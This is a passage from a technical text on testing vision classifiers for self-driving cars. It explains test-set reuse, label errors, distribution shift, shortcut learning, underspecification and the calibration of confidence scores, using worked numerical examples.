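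In practice, ordinary reuse seems to do less harm than the worst case allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decided the final ranking. The two scores generally agreed well, with little evidence of substantial overfitting. (Classifiers do score lower on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, but small differences in the images are a likelier cause than reuse.)

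This should only partly reassure a vehicle developer, because Kaggle participants saw only a score, whereas engineers at a car company may look at all 50 mislabelled images and collect training data to fix the errors. That is sensible engineering, but the engineers learn much more than one bit about the test set from each test, and those images then belong in the tuning set. Someone outside the development team should keep a separate set of drives for the final measurement and record every use of that set.

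### Wrong labels in the test set

A test compares the network's answers with labels that people assigned, sometimes wrongly. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the ImageNet set they examined. In CIFAR-10 they found 54 wrong labels among 10,000 images, slightly more than the invented classifier's 50 errors.

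At an error rate of 0.5%, the test result may reflect the annotators' mistakes as much as the network's. If annotators mislabelled 30 images and the network got all of them right, 30 of the 50 errors counted against it are not errors, and its true error rate on the test set is 0.2%. But the annotators and the network may also make the same mistake, such as overlooking a person in dark clothing under a bridge, and then the test counts the network's answer as correct.

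Developers often recheck only the images on which the network disagreed with the label. This can lower the measured error but never raise it. They should also recheck a random sample of the images on which the network and the label agreed. If they recheck 1,000 such images and find no mistakes, the 3/p rule limits the rate of hidden errors to 0.3%, assuming the images are independent and the second check is reliable. With 50 confirmed errors, the true error rate on the test set could still be about 0.8%.

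### Errors that an average hides

Suppose two networks are tested on the same 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show a pedestrian. The first makes 50 errors, mistaking 45 mailboxes for people and missing 5 pedestrians. The second makes 40 errors, 30 of which are missed pedestrians. The second has the lower test error but misses six times as many pedestrians. A program that always answered "not pedestrian" would be right on 90% of the images.

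For this reason developers also report recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network finds, and precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. The choice of measure can change which network looks better. Roth compared two standard methods on 100 of his datasets using six common measures, and in 31% of cases the better method depended on the measure.

Object detectors usually get a single score, mean average precision. Developers vary the confidence score above which the detector reports an object, and calculate precision and recall at each setting. Average precision summarises the resulting curve for one class, and mean average precision is the mean of these values over all classes. *Common Sense*, an undated article by the data-labelling company Annotell, points out that no value of this score marks a detector as safe enough for the road. A detector can also score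 well overall while doing badly on cyclists. If its average precision is 0.95 for nine classes and 0.35 for cyclists, its mean is 0.89, which is higher than the mean of a detector with 0.88 for every class. The standard calculation gives a child five metres ahead no more weight than one 80 metres away.

Annotell proposes adding pass-or-fail tests. In each scene, people mark the objects the system must find and the areas it must report as empty. A single failure means the car should not go on the road. In the article's example, a published network failed because it missed some parked cars in a street in Münster. Such tests can rule out a network, but passing them does not establish an error rate because people pick the scenes.

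An assessor who wants an error rate for each condition needs far more data. If the test set includes only five night drives and the network makes no errors on them, up to 45% of night drives could still contain errors. Testing more conditions also increases the chance that at least one limit is wrong. To have 95% confidence in 20 limits at once, the assessor needs 99.75% confidence in each, and the 3/p rule becomes 6/p. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% in all 20 conditions, the assessor would then need 6,000 independent, error-free images per condition, or 120,000 in total. At a correlation of 0.5, each drive counts as at most two independent images, so the company would need at least 60,000 drives.

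## Checking whether the measured error will hold on the road

Even 60,000 test drives only show how a classifier performs in driving like that in the test. A classifier with a low test error can still do much worse on the road, for three reasons. The images may change, for example when the company fits new cameras or the first snow falls. The network may rely on a cue that happened to work in the company's data, such as the orange shirts in Koopman's example. Or the network's behaviour on unfamiliar images may depend largely on chance, because the training procedure can produce many different networks with the same test error. More test images from the same source would not reveal any of these problems.

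### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network is tested on and the data it receives in use. Even a slight shift can lower accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave annotators the same task. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point of the ImageNet drop.

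Later papers sometimes blame this drop on researchers reusing the old test sets for a decade. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause. If it were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because developers had tuned them longest against the old images. On CIFAR-10 they lost clearly less than older networks, and on ImageNet slightly less. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and accuracy on the new ImageNet images followed a straight line:

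$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new set. The experiment does not rule out a form of overfitting that reduces every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Annotators had looked at 48 photographs at a time and selected those that showed, say, a goldfish. The share of annotators who select a photograph is its selection frequency. From one pool of correctly labelled photographs, Recht and colleagues built three test sets with different selection rules:

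| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Require a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed the average accuracy by 14 points, roughly the range across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

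The large drop in accuracy on the matched test set was still puzzling, since its photographs had about the same selection frequency as the old ones (0.71). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each photograph, so its measured frequency could be far from the true one. Suppose that 90% of annotators would select a clear photograph and 50% an unclear one, and that 90% of the old test set is clear but only half of the new pool. Among photographs that seven out of ten annotators selected, 82% would be clear in the old test set and 33% in the new pool. Matching the measured frequencies would therefore put more unclear photographs in the new test set, making it harder.

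Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 annotators and found average frequencies of 85% for the old test set and 81% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The developers of a pedestrian dataset must decide whether to keep image regions where annotators disagree about a dark or half-hidden figure. Suppose they discard these regions, which make up 5% of the total. If the network mislabels 0.5% of the regions they keep and would mislabel 10% of those they discard, its test error is 0.5%, but its error on all the regions is about 1%. On the road the network has to classify the difficult regions too, so an assessor should ask how many the developers removed and by what rule.

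### Grass verges and other shortcuts

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a small neural network to steer a Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he drove for a few minutes on each trip while the computer recorded the camera images and his steering, and then let the network take over. This went well until the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to tell where the road was going, and the bridge looked different.

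More test drives on roads with grass verges would have made the network look better without exposing the fault. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that classifies any animal on grass as a cow because the camels in its training images stood on sand. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that image texture and, in medical data, doctors' habits can also be shortcuts.

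Relying on a shortcut sometimes lowers the test error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps to predict the label in such data, so a network that ignores it may have a higher test error. Developers who pick the network with the lowest test error would then pick one that relies on the ink, although nobody will have marked the lesions when the classifier is in use.

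Waterbirds is a partly synthetic dataset for measuring how much accuracy suffers when a network uses the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. Its training images mostly show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and networks typically do worst on waterbirds against land. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) reports only 57.3% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training. Kumar then altered every training image in a fixed way and noted which of the network's labels changed. Images that fit the shortcut mostly kept their labels, while the labels of the exceptions, which the network had memorized one by one, changed far more often. Rebalancing the training towards these exceptions raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when people had labelled the groups by hand.

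Developers can use this method without knowing the shortcut in advance, but the training data must include some examples where the shortcut fails. The method could not have helped Pomerleau if his recordings included no bridges.

But a few exceptions are not enough to measure progress. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that tuning scores overestimated how well corrected networks would do on test data, and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings. One cause was that some groups had very few tuning images. Suppose a group has two images and each network has an even chance of getting each one right. If the developers try ten unrelated networks, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right by luck.

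### Equal test errors and different behaviour

Even without a misleading cue in the data, a test may not determine how a network behaves elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same test error that behave differently in other conditions. They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

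$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and $D$ is the number of days that person stays infectious. At first almost everyone can catch it, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference. It is 0.3 per day both for $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and for $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but 23% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 40% in the second.

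To look for the same problem in a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues:

1. train several networks on the same data with the same design and settings, changing only a detail such as the random seed;
2. check that their ordinary test errors are nearly equal;
3. run them on stress tests, which use images that differ from the ordinary test in a way that matters in use;
4. compare how much the networks differ on the stress tests with how much they differ on the ordinary test.

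If the networks all got worse by the same amount, the cause would probably be the data or the design. A wide spread means the seed affected how each network handles the new images.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. Their stress tests included strongly altered versions of the test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

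| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their ordinary scores hardly predicted which would do best on the pixelated ones. Larger networks that had first learned from a much bigger dataset were more accurate but had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 on images with changed contrast. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes, even though the spread in scores on ObjectNet looks small.

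The medical results are less clear-cut because the samples were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' performance varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test, and the smaller sample does not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but not on the new one. Among ten classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, there is about an 11% chance of at least one such result by luck, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

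Random seeds also complicate comparisons between versions of a network. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical test for medical imaging, and finds in simulations that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model is better than another.

A retrained network therefore needs new stress tests even if its test error stays the same. Because of underspecification, developers can also train several networks and install the one that does best on the stress tests, probably without losing ordinary accuracy. They then need fresh stress-test images to measure the chosen network's error.

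### When accuracy carries over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found more order than these results suggest. They compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under a shift for more than 3,000 trained models, including neural networks and older methods. On many datasets the results lay close to a straight line after a rescaling:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

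The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

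Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty and each network a skill $s$, and the network is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

One possible explanation is that a new set of images changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the same way for every network, which would put all the networks on one line. This assumes that the same images are hard for every network, which is doubtful if one relies on grass and another on lane markings.

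Suppose the line for a new city has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.4. The pedestrian classifier's accuracy of 99.5% on the existing test data corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations. The line converts this to 1.92 in the new city, which is an error rate of about 2.8%. A better network, with an error rate of 0.2% on the existing data, would have an error rate of about 1.4% there. The developers could then improve the classifier for the new city by improving it on their existing data, but they would need labelled images from the new city to find the line.

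Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without these labels. They ran pairs of networks on the same images and counted how often both gave the same answer. When accuracies lay on a line, the rates of agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset, so developers can find the accuracy line from unlabelled video. If one pair agrees on 99.0% of images from familiar cities and 95.5% from the new city, and another pair on 99.4% and 96.9%, the line through these points has a slope of about 0.9 and an offset of about −0.4. In practice developers would use more pairs, which they could get from versions saved during a single training run.

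On the eight datasets where the pattern held, the better of two versions of this method gave estimates that were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. On the two where it did not hold, the estimates were off by about 5 points. The agreement rates did not form a clear line on those two datasets either, so developers could have noticed the problem without labels. The method could warn a company that its classifier does badly in a new city, but its estimates are usually off by more than 0.5 points, so it could not show that the classifier's error there is 0.5%.

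### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found a serious exception to the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The relationship was also less regular for some artificial changes, such as random noise in the pixels.

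In a broader test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, and checked whether each method ranked the models in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. The agreement method's correlation was 0.99 on artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.47 on Waterbirds, 0.16 on CelebA (a set of celebrity faces) and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays.

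These three datasets all contain strong shortcuts. In CelebA, most people with blond hair are women, and networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Networks that have learned the same shortcut can agree on a wrong label. Ten pedestrian classifiers trained on the same data, for example, might all label a wheelchair user "not a pedestrian". When Yu and colleagues divided a different dataset into groups without such a shortcut, the methods they tried on it mostly worked.

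An average over all the new images can also hide groups for which better ordinary accuracy does not help. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar images on which the line broke down. Chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. A deliberate search for exceptions tends to find some, so these results do not show how common they are. They do show that a classifier with a better average in a new city may make more errors on people carrying umbrellas.

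Researchers may also have overestimated how general the pattern is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks leave out the shifts in which a shortcut becomes harmful. The line can slope downwards, so that networks with better ordinary accuracy do worse elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a downward slope on handwritten digits and satellite images by combining a shortcut with many wrong labels. On the satellite images, the line sloped upwards again when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. Developers who train until their classifier fits every label have another reason to check those labels.

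### Why rare objects dominate the remaining risk

Engineers usually fix common problems first because they see them most often. Suppose ten common problems, such as low sun, each cause an error in one drive in 1,000, and 10,000 rare ones, such as a particular carnival costume, each cause an error in one drive in a million. Each group affects 1% of drives. After 10,000 drives, the engineers have seen each common problem about ten times, and about 100 of the rare ones. If they fix all of these, 9,900 rare problems remain, which affect 0.99% of drives. Fixing the problems found in another 10,000 drives would reduce this only to 0.98%.

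Koopman made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). The argument depends on how the rare problems are distributed, which nobody knows in advance. It also assumes that each problem needs its own fix, but a network that learns to recognize people by their shape might handle thousands of costumes at once.

Driving datasets show that detectors are weak on unusual objects. *CODA* (2022) collected 1,500 road scenes containing objects that rarely appear in training data. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these scenes. The scenes were chosen for their difficulty, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary driving. In 2025 Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset of about 12 hours of driving in situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, collecting as much would take at least 40,000 hours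 of ordinary driving. The same year, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had hit chains and gates.

A dataset can cover a group poorly even when that group is common in the world. *Bias Behind the Wheel* tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street images and found that their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children are smaller in the images and less common in the data.

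### Testing by condition, by alteration and by place

Developers can start by dividing the test results into slices, such as night, rain, children, and people using wheelchairs. Most of the conditions come from the operational design domain, and accident records can suggest others. Developers also need to test combinations, because a network may work in darkness and in rain but fail when it is both dark and raining. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairs of values, and a handful of well-chosen drives can include every pair at least once. These drives can reveal gross failures, but estimating an error rate for each pair would take far more drives, and some failures may occur only when three conditions coincide.

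Slices show only differences that someone has labelled. To look for shortcuts, developers can alter one feature of an image and see whether the classification changes, much as Pomerleau did. They might recolour a person's orange shirt, replace the pavement with grass, or remove the bus stop in the background. The network should still classify the person as a pedestrian after any of these changes. D'Amour and colleagues call these tests contrastive evaluations. Because the altered image differs from the original in only one feature, developers can tell which change caused an error. Simulated scenes allow larger changes, provided that the network responds to them much as it does to camera images.

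Developers can also degrade whole images with blur, noise or artificial snow. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tested standard detectors this way, including some for street scenes, and their performance dropped to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Such tests are easy to run, but good results on artificial snow are not enough evidence that a detector will work in real snow, which also covers the kerbs and changes how people dress and walk.

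Developers can test how a network handles natural changes by holding out whole cities, later dates, seasons or camera types from training. Miller and colleagues trained networks on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored them by their accuracy in the region of the world where they did worst. A vehicle company could similarly train on two years of drives, test on the third, and report accuracy in the worst city as well as the average.

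Holding out a city is a weaker test if the classifier started from a network already trained on billions of web images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard tests of this kind may be too easy for large pretrained networks, possibly because their earlier training data included similar images. Testing on images taken after that training is stricter than testing on a new city, because the web images may well show the city but cannot show scooters introduced later.

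### Estimating how much is still unseen

All these tests depend on someone having thought of the condition or met the object. Developers can estimate how often the car will meet something new by using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If they have recorded $n$ drives and $n_1$ kinds of unusual object or situation appeared exactly once, the probability that the next drive contains a new kind is about

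$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

In the example with 10,000 rare problems, the engineers encountered about 100 of them exactly once in 10,000 drives. The formula gives 1%, close to the true figure of 0.99%, even though the engineers know nothing about the other 9,900 problems. If nearly every problem in their log had appeared many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

The estimate depends on what counts as a new kind of object. Engineers who list every carnival costume separately will get a higher estimate than those who write "person in costume". People also need to review a random sample of the video, because a log that relies on the car's own detections leaves out whatever the network missed. A new kind of object does not always cause an error, so the company should run the classifier on each one when it first appears and record the result. The estimate assumes that future drives resemble those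 in the log, so a company that has logged only summer drives in one city cannot use it for winter or another city.

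## Deciding what a confidence score is worth

However carefully developers test, the car's classifier will still mislabel some images. This would be less dangerous if the confidence score fell whenever the label was likely to be wrong, because the planner could then slow down. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar reason for studying these scores, which is that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot tell with confidence whether an obstacle is present. But if the planner acts on the score, developers need evidence about how reliable the score is, as well as how accurate the labels are.

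### Measuring calibration

To measure how well a network is calibrated, developers sort the test images into bins of similar scores, since two images rarely get exactly the same score. For each bin they compare the average score with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

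Here $|B_m|$ of the $n$ test images fall into bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the network labels correctly, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. Suppose the invented pedestrian classifier gives these results:

| Confidence score | Images | Wrong labels | Average score | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 100 | 25 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
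| 0.90 to 0.99 | 400 | 16 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 9,500 | 9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

The ECE is 0.01 × 5.0 + 0.04 × 1.0, or about 0.1 percentage points. Any classifier with few errors can have an ECE this low. If this network gave every answer the same score, the scores would be useless, but the ECE would be only 0.5 points for a score of 1.00 and zero for a score of 0.995. An assessor should therefore compare the ECE with the error rate. Guo and colleagues do this for a network that reads house numbers. Its ECE was only 0.44%, but its error rate was also low, at 1.98%, so the ratio of the two was similar to that of other networks.

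The choice of bins also affects the result. Suppose answers scored 0.98 are right 92% of the time, and equally many answers scored 0.92 are right 98% of the time. In a single bin, the average score and the share of right answers are both 95%, so the two faults cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can hide calibration error in this way but never add to it, if there are enough data to measure each bin exactly. For one ImageNet network they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, and at least twice that with finer bins. (Their measure squares the gaps before averaging them.)

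Finer bins, however, contain fewer images, so chance alone can create gaps. In a bin of 50 independent images that all score 0.90, even a perfectly calibrated network would typically show a gap of about 3 points. The 5-point gap in the first row of the table could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, within one family of networks, the more accurate ones looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse with others.

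Kumar and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by subtracting an estimate of it from each bin's squared gap. They also propose rounding the scores so that the network can output only a fixed set of values. An assessor can then simply count the errors at each value. If the last row of the table were one such value, 9 errors in 9,500 independent images would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.17% on the error rate of those answers.

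### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their time were often overconfident. A network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, and most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. They suggest that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence scores. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

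Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the numbers from the last layer by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest loss on the tuning set, which takes a fraction of a second. If the last layer outputs 3.2 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "not pedestrian", a temperature of 2 lowers the pedestrian score from 0.90 to 0.75. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

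Temperature scaling never changes a label, because the class with the highest score still has the highest score. With two classes, it also keeps the images in the same order by score. A wrong label that scored higher than most right ones still does, so the planner can't use the scores to separate right labels from wrong ones any better than before.

Newer networks are often better calibrated from the start. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, even after temperature scaling. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. One network had an ECE of about 1.8% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters more. The textbook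 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites another large analysis with similar results. Developers can therefore no longer safely assume that an accurate network is overconfident, or that it isn't, and have to measure its calibration.

It is less clear what to measure for object detectors, because a detector can name the right class but draw the box in the wrong place. Developers usually count a detection as right if its box overlaps a labelled object enough. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues argued in 2024 that common ways of evaluating detector calibration lead to wrong conclusions. In their experiments, simple corrections made after training and adapted to detectors worked better than special training methods.

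For a planner, the label may matter less than what happens next. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) calibrate the probability that a system controlled by camera images will stay safe, for example that a racing car will stay on the track for a given number of images. They tested their method in two simulations and on small physical cars. Calibrated probabilities were easier to predict far ahead than a plain "safe" or "unsafe". The approach is promising, but staying on a track is much simpler than driving on a street with pedestrians.

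### Fifty errors at night

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test images show pedestrians at night, and that all 50 errors are among them. The network gives every answer a confidence score of 0.995. Its accuracy and its average score are both 99.5%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it misclassifies half of the images of pedestrians at night.

Calibration only requires that answers with a given score are right at that rate on average. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 answers a score of 0.995, and 100 of them are about people at night. If 50 of those 100 are wrong and the other 9,900 answers are all right, the score is still calibrated, because 99.5% of the answers are right overall. A planner that uses 0.995 as the chance of being right about the person ahead would be using a number that is far too high at night, when only half of those answers are right.

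The car has a clock and a light sensor, so the planner can take darkness into account. If the test set contains 500 night images, the classifier is right on 90% of them, and the planner can use this lower figure. It cannot use the 50% figure, because it would first have to establish that there is a pedestrian.

A single temperature does not solve the problem. A temperature of about 2.4 lowers the nighttime score from 0.995 to 0.90, but it also lowers the daytime scores to 0.90, even though those answers are always right. Developers could fit separate temperatures for day and night, but this works only for conditions that the car can recognize and for which the developers have enough images.

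### Missed detections without a score

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and so no score. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with a score of 0.95, and 950 of them are real. Its scores are perfectly calibrated. If the images contain 1,100 pedestrians, the detector has missed 150 of them, or 14%, and none of these misses affects the ECE.

Some of these people may have received a low score that the software discarded, because many detectors drop every box below a threshold such as 0.3 to limit false alarms. The classifier's score can also be lost. If the classifier labels a person "not pedestrian" with a score of 0.55 and the object list includes only pedestrians, the planner receives no information about how uncertain the label was. Developers can fix this by passing doubtful objects to the planner. For people who received no box at all, the car needs other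 evidence, such as a radar echo or a track from earlier images.

### Scores far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network, which uses a function that replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), becomes extremely confident about some very unfamiliar inputs. These networks divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, each number the last layer produces is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

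Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually stays in one for good. There, the lead of the highest class $k$ over any other class $l$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

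where $v$ and $a$ are the weights and constants of that region. The lead grows with $\alpha$, so the score approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights in the region. Temperature scaling only divides the lead by a constant, so the score still approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. They therefore also ran an experiment, in which they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's score reached 99.9%, then cut the values back to the permitted range. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had scores above 95%. A car would rarely see such noise unless its camera failed, but the experiment shows that an image can get a high score without resembling anything in the training set.

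Milder changes are more relevant to driving. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured calibration under distribution shift by distorting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE across distortions, in percentage points, and the ECE that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
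|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones, because developers had chosen the temperature using undistorted images. Calibration seems to hold up better in newer networks. Minderer and colleagues found that it declined more slowly for vision transformers than for most older designs, and that larger networks stayed better calibrated under distortion. In their tests, the network families that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images also tended to be best calibrated on several shifted datasets. They think it is reasonable to hope that this pattern extends to shifts nobody anticipated, but none of their datasets came from a car's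 camera.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data with different random seeds. The car runs all of them and averages their scores. If five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.22, the average is 0.69, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. The method uses the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, since networks that differ only in their seeds tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images.

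Ensembles had the best calibration under strong distortion in the study by Ovadia and colleagues. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. On data about online advertisements, however, the ensembles' median ECE was 10.0%, slightly worse than the 9.7% for an ordinary network. Ensembles also give no warning when all the networks have the same weakness, such as failing to recognize wheelchair users.

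Bayesian methods use a similar average in principle. Instead of one set of weights $w$, they consider every possible set and weight each by how plausible it is given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can calculate this integral for millions of weights, so developers approximate it. With dropout, the program processes the image several times, switching off randomly chosen parts of the network each time, and averages the results. Variational inference replaces the distribution of the weights with a simpler one, often a separate bell curve for each weight. In tests on handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary images but gave the best probabilities under strong shifts. It was hard to apply to larger networks, and a version that needs less computation because it covers only the last layer did not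 improve on an ordinary network.

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation and memory of one, and dropout needs the extra computation but not the extra memory. If developers have to shrink each network to fit five into the car, they may lose accuracy, so they should compare the ensemble with the best single network that could run on the same hardware.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

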